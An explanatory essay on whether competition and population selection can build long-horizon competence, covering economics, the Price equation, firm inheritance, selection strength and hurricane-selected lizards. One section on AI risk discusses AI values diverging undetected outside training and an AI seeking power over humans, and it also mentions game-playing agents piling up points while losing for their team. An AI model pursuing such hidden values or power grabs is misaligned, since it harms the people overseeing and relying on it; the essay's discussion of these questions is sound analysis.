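# Can competition select for long-horizon competence when no single agent gets clear feedback?

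## The argument that competition can learn what individuals cannot

Long-horizon competence is skill at decisions whose results come late, come rarely or are hard to separate from the effects of other causes. Examples are setting a company's strategy, preparing for a war and holding reserves against a crisis that may come once in a century. Practice teaches such skills badly because it works through feedback. Since 1950, economists have discussed whether competition might produce them instead. They argue that firms that decide badly go out of business, so after enough time the remaining firms decide well, whether or not anyone inside them understands why. People have since applied the same reasoning to investors, traditional customs and artificial intelligence (AI).

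### A business that hears only whether it went bankrupt

Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers and staff make millions or billions of decisions over many years, such as which shop to rent, whom to hire and what to advertise. If the company fails, the cause may have been hiring the wrong accountant or spending too little on research, or perhaps a political crisis abroad would have sunk it anyway. The managers have one bit of information, bankrupt or not, with which to judge all those decisions. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result.

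Learning whether a firm failed in a given year usually provides less than one bit of information. If the firm had a 5 per cent chance of failing, the outcome provides about 0.29 bits on average, because survival was already very likely.

Machine learning gives some idea of how much unclear feedback slows learning. Gwern cites a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that learned the video game Pong from wins and losses. Suppose it plays 100 games of 200 moves each and wins 12. The program then makes all 2,400 moves from the won games more likely and all 17,600 moves from the lost games less likely, including the good returns. This works because, over thousands of games, good returns precede wins slightly more often than bad ones do. Evolutionary methods, which score many slightly different programs on their final results without evaluating individual moves, need roughly 3 to 10 times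 as many games. By contrast, a program called PILCO builds a model of its surroundings and traces each action through to its consequences. It can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in about 10 attempts, where methods like Karpathy's may struggle to do so in 10,000, but the computation becomes unmanageable on much harder problems.

The managers of the bankrupt firm have neither such a model nor thousands of games to learn from, but a whole economy does have something like thousands of games. Gwern argues that, across many companies, the survivors will on average have made better decisions than the companies that failed, though this selection comes at enormous cost and works only under certain conditions.

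### Learning, imitation and selection

In individual learning, an agent changes its behaviour in response to its own results. In imitation, an agent copies another agent's practice, which spreads a trait without anyone dying or going bankrupt. In population selection, the make-up of a population changes because some members last, grow or get copied more than others, whether or not any member learns.

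A slightly extended example from the economist Armen Alchian separates population selection, individual learning and imitation. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. Before long the only cars still moving are on that road. No driver foresaw anything or changed course, so this result comes entirely from population selection, though an onlooker might call the remaining drivers far-sighted. The example can be extended with a driver who learns, by noticing after an hour that there are no stations, turning back while there is enough petrol and trying another road. Another driver imitates, by hearing which cars are still moving and following them.

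With 5,000 travellers and 100 roads, selection leaves about 50 people on the right road and strands about 4,950. Learning and imitation strand far fewer people, but they require information that selection does not. A learner has to survive a wrong choice and recognise that it was wrong, while an imitator has to know who is succeeding and, preferably, which of their actions matter. This information is scarce when results take decades to appear or when failure destroys whoever experiences it.

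However, the travellers who got through have no skill at choosing roads. Alchian then moves the petrol to a different road, where some of the stranded cars start up again, and the travellers who succeeded earlier have no advantage. For selection to favour competence over luck, travellers would have to differ in some lasting habit, such as reading maps, that beats chance over repeated journeys.

### From Alchian and Friedman to two levels of learning

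Alchian wanted economics to drop the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit, which he thought was meaningless under uncertainty. He argued that a firm can't follow an instruction to maximise profit when every option has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a historical study of the paper, traces his concern with uncertainty to his work on military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation. He proposed that economists rely instead on a simpler premise, that firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear. Even if every employer truthfully reported that higher wages would not change how many people they employ, firms that happened to use less labour for each unit of capital would have lower costs than their rivals after a wage rise, and would make up more of the industry a few years later.

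Alchian had little faith in trial and error by the individual firm. It works only if the firm can compare its result with what its other options would have brought, and if every step along the way is an improvement. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock and still be far from the top of the mound. In a changing market, a firm cannot even meaningfully compare this year's result with last year's, because the two come from different conditions. So firms copy what seems to have worked for others. Alchian saw customary mark-ups and standard accounting ratios as imitations of past success that had become rules. In his analogy with evolution, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

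Alchian's claim for this process was modest. Survivors need only be better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody tries hard. They may also be lucky. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses that lead. About a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen are still playing after a thousand. The chance that a pair is still playing after *n* tosses of a fair coin is roughly √(2/(π*n*)), so a game a hundred times longer leaves a tenth as many players. A firm's survival for a hundred years is therefore weak evidence of skill unless one knows how many firms started with it and what risks they took.

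Others made much stronger claims than Alchian. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, recount how Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that strong competition would in the long run leave only firms that had almost or completely optimised, through skill or good luck. Milton Friedman used the same reasoning in 1953 to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximise their returns. If natural selection removes firms that fail to do so, economists may treat the remaining firms as if they maximised, whatever habits or accidents actually drive their decisions. But selection can only choose among behaviours that some firm tries, so it cannot leave profit maximisers if no firm maximises profit.

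Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that economists who appeal to such a process ought to model it. Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson did, and when prices were fixed and every firm could use the same technology, profit maximisers reinvested the most and came to dominate. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner got a different answer in 1999 for firms with uncertain profits. In their model, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out everything above a certain reserve, and a run of losses eventually exhausts any fixed reserve. The firms most likely to survive follow more cautious policies than the most profitable one. Blume and Easley conclude that the selection hypothesis holds in only some economies, so anyone defending Friedman's version has to argue for it case by case.

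Gwern describes selection and learning as two levels of one process. The outer level is slow selection through death, bankruptcy or reproductive failure, which needs huge numbers of cases but depends on the final result. The inner level is a fast learner, such as a brain or a company's planning department, which uses richer signals that may mislead it. For example, a firm can track its number of daily users for years and improve it every quarter, but eventually the users have to bring in profits. In an experiment at the AI company DeepMind, 30 programs learned to play capture-the-flag in teams. Each learned quickly from points scored during play, but a program could pile up points by itself and still lose the match for its team. So after each set of matches, the experimenters used wins to compare the programs and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the better ones. The alterations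 included how much weight each program gave to the various kinds of points. Selection therefore only had to favour the programs that were learning from the right things, without finding the right move in any situation.

Gwern calls the outer level unbiased, which is true almost by definition when the outcome is survival. But the two-level picture does not establish whether survival is a good measure of competence.

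### Why the question matters for AI risk

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs about the world but not its values. False beliefs lead to predictions that turn out wrong. A navigation system that misreads the tides will run ships aground whatever its goals. But if an AI's goals match its trainers' wishes in every situation they test and differ elsewhere, the tests will neither reveal nor correct the difference. Yudkowsky cited human evolution as a precedent. It selected strictly for reproductive success and produced a species that can reach the Moon and no longer cares much about maximising its number of descendants. On this view, different AI systems should converge on competence because there is roughly one right answer to how the world works, but their values could end up almost anywhere.

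Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, describes the reply from Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, who expect values to carry over to new situations better than abilities do. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to bring it about, and someone who doesn't know how to engineer a plague can still oppose one. An AI that had learned human preferences could likewise apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes doubts that the preferences would stay the same once an AI was inventing new options and concepts for itself.

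That dispute is about values, but the claim about competence also has a weakness, because reality can correct only errors whose results reach the AI or its training process in a form it can use. A chess program can detect checkmate, and proof-checking software can confirm a formal proof. Byrnes points out that no such check exists for military strategy, law or running a business. He imagines a cynic who adds that these fields have made no real progress because of this, and that capitalism provides feedback only when ineffective companies go bankrupt. Byrnes thinks this view is far too strong but contains some truth.

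Recent AI systems perform unevenly, as one would expect if feedback matters. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with easily verified answers and performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. But open-ended research is difficult in several ways, so the trials cannot show that missing feedback caused the poor results.

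An AI might acquire strategic skill without feedback on strategy. Byrnes emphasizes discernment, his term for the sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. Mathematicians used it to build modern mathematics long before proof-checking software existed, and it improves with use. A commenter on Richard Ngo's essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* expects developers to train AI systems to reason well on tasks with quick results and then transfer that reasoning to tasks with slow results. Both routes depend on skills learned where errors are visible carrying over to tasks where errors stay hidden.

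Population selection would restore the claim that competence converges, without relying on such a transfer. If AI systems with poor strategic judgement, or the organisations that depend on them, keep losing to competitors, the systems still in use will have good judgement, even though no developer knew how to train it. An AI trying to take power from humans would need this kind of judgement and would have little chance to practise. Population selection may also complicate the other half of Yudkowsky's contrast, because competition selects among values too when an AI's values affect how long it lasts or how widely people copy it.

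### The argument in six premises

1. Members of the population differ in long-horizon competence, and the differences last from one decision to the next.
2. New members inherit the difference or copy it. Inheritance here means the degree to which new members resemble the successful ones they descend from or imitate. Gwern doubts that firms meet this condition, because a successful company that sets up a new one often fails to pass on whatever made it successful.
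3. Selection is strong and fast enough to beat chance. A population's make-up also changes through luck alone, which biologists call drift, and Borel's coin-tossers are a reminder of how long luck can last.
4. Survival depends on competence, including competence at rare events. A firm that has never met a financial crisis may have survived because it is unprepared for one, if the money it saved on reserves helped it to outgrow its rivals.
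5. Conditions stay similar enough that what worked for past members works for present ones.
6. The decision recurs. Some members must already have faced it, or something close to it, and won or lost by it, before selection can prepare the members that face it next.

If all six conditions hold, later members of the population will tend to handle a kind of decision well even though none of them had the chance to learn it. If some conditions fail, the outcome depends on which ones. When members have no lasting differences, traits are not inherited, or selection is too weak, the population stays about as incompetent as it began, however many of its members are eliminated. When survival rewards something other than competence, the population changes, and an observer may easily mistake the survivors for experts. When the environment changes or the decision is new, the survivors may be competent,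 but at something other than the decision they now face.

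## What selection needs in order to build competence

Removing incompetent firms raises average competence. The improvement lasts only as long as the surviving firms do, because later entrants bring whatever competence they have inherited, copied or worked out for themselves. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, separates these two steps and applies to firms and computer programs as well as to animals.

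### Separating selection from inheritance

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published the equation in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, presents it as a comparison between a group of parents and a group of offspring. The change in the average trait from one group to the other is the sum of a selection part and a transmission part. The selection part is the covariance between the parents' trait and their relative fitness, meaning how strongly the two vary together. The transmission part is the average difference between offspring and their own parents, with fitter parents counting for more. In symbols,

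Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a member's score on the trait, *w* is its fitness divided by the population's average fitness, Δ*z* is its offspring's score minus its own, and E is the average over all parents.

Suppose four firms score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for competence, an average of 2.5. The weakest closes without a successor, the middle two leave one successor each, and the best leaves two. Their relative fitnesses are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the covariance between fitness and competence is 0.75. If every successor is an exact copy, the average rises by 0.75, to 3.25. If both successors of the best firm score 3 instead of 4, the transmission part is −0.5 and the average rises by only 0.25.

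The Price equation follows from its definitions and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know that. The equation is useful here because we can use it to find what an argument has left out. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, notes that people who apply it often keep the selection part and drop the transmission part, and that critics object to this. Anyone who argues straight from bankruptcies to competent industries also leaves out transmission.

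Gardner also shows that the selection part equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that relates fitness to the trait. The selection part is therefore zero if all firms are equally competent, which makes the variance zero, or if competence has no bearing on which firms last, which makes the slope zero. Biologists often use a member's expected fitness rather than its actual fitness to keep luck out of the calculation.

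### What ten rounds of failure can do

Animal and plant breeders use a simpler formula, *R* = *h*²*S*. The selection differential, *S*, is the difference between the average of the selected parents and the average of their whole population. Heritability, *h*², is the fraction of that difference that reaches the next generation, and *R* is the resulting change. In one population of red deer, for example, females that gave birth earlier in the year had more offspring over their lives. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* reports a selection differential of 1.37 days and a heritability of 0.17, and so predicts that births will move earlier by about a quarter of a day per generation.

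Suppose a wave of failures leaves the surviving firms 0.2 standard deviations more competent, on average, than the original population. If competence follows a bell curve, removing exactly the least competent tenth would do this. Newcomers then replace the whole population. Average competence rises by 0.02 standard deviations if they inherit a tenth of the survivors' advantage, and by 0.2 if they copy the survivors perfectly.

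Ten such rounds would raise the average firm by 0.2 standard deviations in the first case, placing it above 58 per cent of the original population, and by 2.0 in the second, placing it above 98 per cent.

This sum ignores the fact that each round removes some of the variation that later rounds act on, and perfect copying does not replace it. If each round removes the worst tenth and exact copies of the rest fill the gaps, ten rounds leave only the types that made up the top 35 per cent of the original population. Their average is about 1.06 standard deviations above the original average, roughly half of what the simple sum suggests. To get further, the population needs new variants, some of them better than any it already has.

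The sum also assumes that each generation keeps all the gains of earlier generations. That is reasonable for genes, but new firms may take most of their habits from the wider society, which the bankruptcies have not changed. If newcomers inherit a tenth of their predecessors' total difference from the original population, the improvement levels off at about 0.022 standard deviations within ten rounds.

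Culling removes the worst members once, and its benefit fades as the survivors leave. Cumulative selection repeats the removal over many generations with faithful copying, so small advantages build up. An industry with a high failure rate may have plenty of culling but very little cumulative selection.

Frequent deaths can also appear to favour a useful trait without changing later generations. In *The 'algebra of evolution'*, Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020) analysed 26 breeding seasons of superb fairy-wrens, a small Australian songbird. About 40 per cent of young birds died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and heavier chicks were more likely to survive. Weight was partly heritable, so the breeder's equation predicts heavier chicks over time, but the average weight had not risen. The researchers found no sign that genes for greater weight were associated with survival. They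 suspect that good years and good times of the season both produced heavier chicks and kept more of them alive. Their estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small genetic effect. An economic boom could similarly give firms the money to look well managed and also keep them in business.

### The case that corporations do not evolve

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used the Price equation against a common claim, that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics are enough for evolution. He wanted to know how much selection pressure there would be. For evolution to produce complex adaptations, he argued, all of these conditions have to hold:

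- Members of the population make copies of themselves.
- They differ substantially in their characteristics.
- They differ substantially in how much they reproduce.
- The characteristics stay correlated with reproduction.
- Descendants inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations.
- New members frequently make up a significant share of the breeding population.
- All this continues through many rounds.

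Corporations differ a great deal, and some do much better than others. Yudkowsky thought that selection among them is limited mainly by poor inheritance and too few generations. Much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who cannot be copied when it sets up a subsidiary. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can accumulate over no more than about four generations. DNA, by comparison, copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters per generation. He estimated that even with copying that accurate, corporations would be at most ten generations into their evolution.

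He accepted that incompetent corporations go bankrupt, so the ones we see are more competent than a random sample. He compared them with stars. Stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be in the sky tonight, but a long-lived star does not pass on its longevity, so nobody expects stars to develop machinery for burning longer.

People design companies, and a complex feature of a company may take hundreds of bits of information to specify. Yudkowsky estimated that whether the company goes bankrupt adds only a handful. One bit rules out half of a set of equally likely possibilities. If one firm in a thousand survives, its survival provides about 10 bits, enough to pick one business plan out of a thousand. An economy would need to start with about 10⁶⁰ firms to find a plan with 200 bits of detail by random trial and a single round of bankruptcy. Yudkowsky's figures are illustrations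 rather than measurements, but moderate errors would not close such a large gap. On this account, human intelligence does nearly all the design, and competition makes a small correction afterwards.

Fitness in the equation is relative, so a gene that saves its whole species from extinction does not become more common by doing so, because it helps carriers and non-carriers equally. Similarly, a bank whose caution prevented a general financial crisis would gain no advantage over its reckless rivals by doing so, because they would survive too.

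Gwern reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Corporations vary and undergo selection, but they do not replicate. If they did, Gwern argues, every business today might descend from one extraordinarily efficient company of fifty years ago, whose offspring would have taken over one industry after another. Instead, large differences in efficiency persist between firms, an acquired company tends to keep its old character, and many companies cannot preserve even their own culture as they grow and age. The transmission term of the Price equation can therefore be negative over a single firm's lifetime, before it has any offspring.

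### What new firms inherit from old ones

Gwern's version goes too far if it means firms pass nothing on. In 1982 Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that a firm's routines work like genes. Routines are its regular ways of doing things, such as setting prices, training staff or deciding which projects to fund. They outlast individual employees, and a founder who leaves one firm to start another can take them to the new one. The economist Steven Klepper treated such spin-offs as organisational reproduction, as AcaWiki's *Employee startups in high-tech industries* explains.

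Law firms provide a fairly direct test. *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002) traced 513 law partnerships in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. It counted 137 as offspring of another local firm because a founder had worked there within the previous three years. Offspring were less likely to fail in their first six years than firms without local parents. However, offspring of recently failed parents failed at about twice the rate of other offspring. Founders who had been name partners, the most senior lawyers in a firm, set up practices that resembled the parent more closely in their staffing and fields of law.

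This is evidence of inheritance, but it does not show that the new firms inherited competence. A lawyer leaving a failing firm has fewer clients to bring along, and good firms may hire people who would have made good founders anyway. Phillips counted a firm as failed if it dropped out of the legal directory or shrank to one lawyer, which can happen to a competent partnership. Name partners also lost much of their advantage as founders when they came from large firms, perhaps because they brought elaborate procedures that did not suit a small one. Phillips concludes that firms may pass on routines whether or not they are useful.

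The parent firms also suffered. Their failure rate rose more than fourfold just after a member left to found a competitor, then gradually fell. Part of what looks like copying between firms is a transfer, because when a partner leaves, the old firm loses much of what the new one gains in clients and expertise. When a bacterium divides, by contrast, both cells have the full set of genes.

Other industries show a similar pattern. *Employee Spinoffs and Other Entrants* (Hirakawa et al., 2010) found that Brazilian firms started by former employees of existing companies closed less often than new firms without a parent company. *Parental endowments versus business acumen* cites many studies in which founders benefited from what they brought from their former employers, and in which better firms had better spin-offs, although its own case, from a low-tech service industry, did badly. Klepper's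 *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry* attributes Detroit's dominance in car making to four successful early firms whose many spin-offs also succeeded. *Scaling Production* has since questioned this explanation, partly because Klepper relied mainly on how long firms survived.

The inherited advantage may not last long even within one generation. According to *Do Employee Spinoffs Learn Markets from Their Parents?*, spin-offs have a head start in their parents' export markets, but it shrinks every year and is no longer statistically detectable after four years. That is much too short for cumulative selection, which needs an advantage to reach grandchildren and their descendants. If each generation kept half of its parent's advantage, a sixteenth would be left after four generations.

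Franchising is a more deliberate attempt at copying. A restaurant chain writes its procedures in a manual, trains each new operator to follow them and inspects the results. It can reproduce its menu, kitchen layout and stock control quite accurately. But the judgement that head office used to choose a strategy is much harder to write down. Most outlets never need that judgement, because head office continues to make the strategic decisions.

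Branches that a company opens itself are another form of copying. The Strategic Management Society's *SMJ study highlights how new establishments of parent firms outperform spinouts* reports that about 59 per cent of such branches reached the age of three, against 64 per cent of spin-offs, but the difference had almost disappeared by age seven. Higher early survival is not necessarily a sign of better management, because inexperienced spin-off founders may take longer to recognise that they should close.

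### Spreading a practice without founding a firm

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay thought he had chosen the wrong unit of selection. One pointed out that companies can copy each other's successful ideas without any company reproducing. Another cited Eric Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats business plans, rather than companies, as the things that evolve. The Price equation can be applied to a population of practices, with each practice's fitness measured by how many firms adopt it. Harré (2025) also notes in *From Firms to Computation* that institutional knowledge passes between organisations as well as from one generation to the next.

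Imitation allows many more rounds of selection in a century than bankruptcy does, but the copies may be inaccurate. In a reply to the comment about Beinhocker, one commenter doubted that people copy a business model accurately, because each person understands it a little differently. Useful ideas may also spread slowly. Another commenter noted that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, a set of methods for finding the causes of defects, even after W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted it for decades. People imitate a practice because they believe it works, but when results take decades to arrive, that belief may depend more on the reputation of the firm using the practice than on the practice itself.

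A different reply accepted Yudkowsky's conditions for building complex adaptations but argued that a single step of selection can have enormous effects without building anything complex. The commenter imagined self-copying machines with a circuit that stops them after a set number of copies. If one machine lost the circuit and its offspring lacked it too, they could multiply without limit.

The same can happen with useful traits. Suppose firms with some valuable habit make up 1 per cent of an industry, and their output doubles relative to everyone else's in every period. After ten periods they account for about 91 per cent of the industry. Firms don't have to reproduce for this to happen, because the habit becomes more common as the firms that have it grow, provided they keep it. Competition can therefore spread competence that people supply. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument as a reason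 to ignore competition, but his main point still holds. Competition of this kind can spread good strategic judgement only if some firms already have it, and it cannot improve on the best of them.

### Exact copies

Software removes the obstacle that Gwern sees in corporations. A copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, plays exactly as well as the original. Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, extends the point to companies staffed entirely by AI. Such a company could copy its best engineer or manager, or whole teams that had worked well together, with their skills and shared knowledge intact. A successful company could then become the template for others, which human companies cannot do. Patel gives this picture only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right.

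With exact copying, the transmission part of the Price equation is zero, so nothing is lost between generations. But if all the copies are the same, their variance is zero and so is the selection part. If an operator ran ten thousand copies of one program and shut down the half with the worst results, the other five thousand would be no better than before. In the earlier example of four firms scoring 1 to 4, replacing all of them with exact copies of the best would raise the average from 2.5 to 4 in a single round, but selection could not raise it further because the firms would then be identical.

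Yudkowsky saw encryption as a way to prevent evolution in self-copying nanomachines. Designers could encrypt the building instructions so that any copying error scrambled them completely, leaving almost no heritable differences. Even if a rare fault passed to the next generation and sped up copying, it might cut the copying time only from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The fault could be perfectly correlated with faster reproduction and still have almost no effect, because selection depends on the size of the differences as well as on how strongly they are correlated.

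Developers who want improvement have to restore variation by training new versions or altering old ones. DeepMind's capture-the-flag experiment did this by replacing weaker programs with altered copies of stronger ones. Software can then preserve each improvement exactly while people or other programs search for the next. How much the AI systems in use differ from one another is a separate question.

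## How strong selection must be to reach a rarely used skill

Suppose some firms have a useful habit and new firms copy it exactly. If the habit seldom affects which firms survive, it may still take thousands of years to spread, or vanish by chance. Biologists measure this effect with the selection coefficient, *s*, the proportional fitness advantage a trait gives per generation. If firms with the habit leave 103 successors for every 100 left by the same number of firms without it, *s* is 0.03. A firm that stays open counts as its own successor.

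### Selection against chance

The odds of a trait are the number of members that have it divided by the number that don't. If the trait gives an advantage of *s*, each generation multiplies the odds by 1 + *s*, so their natural logarithm, the log-odds, rises by about *s*. A habit found in 1 per cent of firms has log-odds of −4.6, and at 50 per cent the log-odds are zero. With a 3 per cent advantage, a habit takes about 4.6/0.03, or roughly 150, generations to spread from 1 per cent of firms to 50 per cent.

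This calculation leaves out drift, or change through luck alone. A new trait usually begins with one carrier, which can fail by chance, as when a firm with an excellent habit closes because its warehouse burns down. Suppose each carrier leaves a random number of successors, drawn from a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of chance events) with mean 1 + *s*. The trait dies out only if every successor's line does. The probability *P* that it lasts therefore satisfies 1 − *P* = e^(−(1+*s*)*P*), and when *s* is small, *P* is close to 2*s*.

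In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky applies this result to a gene with a 3 per cent advantage. The gene has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population (fixation), and otherwise it disappears. Fixation takes 768 generations when it happens, a figure that fits a population of about 100,000.

Traits that make no difference can also take over a population by chance. If only luck determines which of its *N* members leave descendants, one member's descendants will eventually fill the population, and each member has a 1/*N* chance of being that ancestor. When *s* is well below 1/*N*, useful traits take over hardly more often than useless ones, so selection has little influence.

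### Frequency times stakes

A skill for rare decisions affects survival only when the decision comes up. Let *f* be the probability that a firm faces the decision in a given generation, and *b* the amount that the right response adds to its chance of surviving. The expected advantage is *f* × *b*, which roughly equals the selection coefficient *s* if most firms survive most generations.

If a crisis strikes 2 per cent of firms per decade, and firms that respond well survive it 80 per cent of the time while the others survive it 30 per cent of the time, then a prepared firm has a 99.6 per cent chance of lasting the decade and an unprepared one 98.6 per cent, ignoring other causes of failure. Counting a decade as a generation, the selection coefficient is about 0.01, even though the right response adds 50 percentage points to a firm's chance of surviving the crisis. A habit that added one percentage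 point to a firm's chance of survival in every decade, crisis or not, would spread just as fast.

At that rate the habit needs about 4,600 years to spread from 1 per cent of firms to 50 per cent. It spreads even more slowly if staying prepared reduces a firm's growth. A reduction of 1 per cent per decade cancels the advantage, and a larger one makes selection favour the firms that ignore the crisis.

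Chance matters more in small industries. With 50 firms, 1/*N* is 0.02, twice the selection coefficient. The population geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the probability of fixation in a population of any size. It gives the crisis habit a 3.1 per cent chance of taking over if it starts in one of the 50 firms. A habit that makes no difference has a 2 per cent chance, and a habit as harmful as the crisis habit is helpful has a 1.2 per cent chance. An observer who found that all 50 firms shared a habit would therefore learn very little about whether it was useful.

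In an industry of 5,000 firms, a useful habit that starts in one firm has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to all of them. That is a hundred times the chance of a useless habit, and the harmful habit has practically no chance. Most useful habits still disappear while they are rare. Even if 50 firms already have the crisis habit, it has a 37 per cent chance of dying out.

These figures assume that crises hit firms separately. Selection works faster when a crisis hits every firm at once, because its effect then depends on the ratio between the two groups' survival rates. Each general crisis multiplies the ratio of firms with the habit to firms without it by 80/30, or about 2.7, so five crises would take the habit from 1 per cent of firms to more than half. At an average of one crisis every 500 years, this would take about 2,500 years instead of 4,600. If no unprepared firm could survive,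 one crisis would leave only prepared firms, if there were any. But selection would not stop the habit from dying out before the crisis came.

### The price in failures and the limit in bits

Stronger selection spreads a trait sooner, but the biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed that it doesn't change the total number of deaths needed to fix the trait, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains. Stronger selection removes more members per generation, but for fewer generations. For a trait to spread from 1 per cent to 50 per cent of a population, the deaths that result from lacking it must add up to about 3.9 (the natural logarithm of 50) times the size of the population. In an industry of 5,000 firms, nearly 20,000 would have to fail because they lacked the crisis habit.

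Kimura pointed out that Haldane's cost equals the information the population gains. In his measure, a trait that starts in a fraction *p* of the population and spreads to all of it adds log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a trait that starts at 1 per cent adds about 6.6 bits. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) criticises this as a "historical method". The same trait in the same final population adds only one bit if half the members had it at the start.

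The measure also suggests a limit on how fast selection can work. Suppose a population doubles in each generation and half its members then die. If only members without a certain rare trait die, the trait's share doubles, a gain of one bit. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) quotes a passage in which the physicist David MacKay reads Kimura's 1961 paper as setting a maximum of one bit per generation for such a population.

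Researchers disagree about whether sex raises the limit. Worden argued in 1995 that a species can gain at most about one bit per generation, with or without sex. In MacKay's model, sex combines good genes from different parents, which raises the limit to roughly the square root of the genome's size in bits, or about 10,000 bits per generation for a genome of 100 million bits. MacKay attributed the disagreement to Worden's assumption that an individual's genes determine its chance of having children regardless of its competitors. Worden replies that this assumption has little effect on the result. He blames MacKay's assumption that each gene adds a separate amount to fitness, which he calls absurd.

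In another 2007 essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky argued from the one-bit limit that the human genome could hold only about 25 megabytes of meaningful information. Computer simulations did not support his mathematics, as a later summary of the essay notes. The limit of one bit per generation therefore holds in some models but is not a law.

The dispute makes little difference for rare decisions. While the crisis habit is uncommon, its share grows by 1 per cent per decade, or about a seventieth of a bit. Firms that pick up separate practices from many other firms resemble a sexual population, and selection could act on several of their skills at once. But mixing practices does not make any kind of crisis more frequent, so each skill still spreads at its own slow rate.

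### Lizards in hurricanes

Yudkowsky concluded that mutations that are rarely useful are extremely unlikely to spread, and that complex adaptations practically cannot arise without constant use. Hurricanes are a hard test of this conclusion because any one place may go decades without one.

In 2017 biologists measured anoles, small tree-climbing lizards, on Pine Cay and Water Cay in the Turks and Caicos Islands, as a baseline for a project to remove rats. They finished on 4 September. Hurricane Irma hit the islands directly on 8 September, and Hurricane Maria grazed them two weeks later. The team returned in October and surveyed the lizards again, using the same routes and capture methods. Donihue, Herrel and colleagues (2018), in *Hurricane-induced selection on the morphology of an island lizard*, compared 71 lizards caught before the storms with 93 caught after.

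The survivors on both islands had larger toepads, the sticky surfaces anoles grip with. They also had longer front legs, shorter thigh bones and smaller bodies, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Leggy lizards don't survive the storm*. When the researchers put survivors on a perch and blasted them with air, nearly all the lizards moved to the sheltered side and held on. Their back legs slipped first, perhaps because long thighs catch the wind.

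The team did not track individual lizards through the storms, and the people taking the measurements knew which sample was which (Donihue 2018, *Life Sciences Reporting Summary*). The storms might have blown in lizards from elsewhere, or clinging might have lengthened the lizards' front legs. The researchers still consider selection the best explanation, partly because both islands changed in the same way.

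Donihue, Kowaleski and colleagues (2020), in *Hurricane effects on Neotropical lizards span geographic and phylogenetic scales*, caught 117 more lizards 18 months after the first post-storm survey. These lizards' toepads were still roughly a tenth larger than those of lizards of the same length before the storms. The researchers then looked only at lizards small enough to have hatched after 1 April 2018, which excluded any from eggs laid before the hurricanes. This younger group had toepads as large as those of the survivors.

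They also compared 12 island populations of another species, the brown anole, and found larger toepads where more hurricanes had struck in the previous 70 years. The same was true across 188 anole species. Hurricane history accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in front toepads and 13 per cent in back ones, compared with 27 per cent for habitat type. The comparison can't prove that hurricanes caused the difference, but the researchers found no similar relationship with temperature, rainfall or tree height.

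In *Lizards, toepads, and the ghost of hurricanes past*, a commentary on the 2020 study, Huey and Grant question the explanation. Other lizards are hard to find during storms, probably because they take shelter, so anoles may not cling to branches at all. Large toepads might instead help them to climb through the broken vegetation afterwards. Huey and Grant also ask why toepads stay large for decades. If smaller ones were better before a storm, selection should favour them again once it has passed. They suggest that weaker, more frequent storms may keep selecting for large toepads. They also note that nobody had measured how heritable toepad size is.

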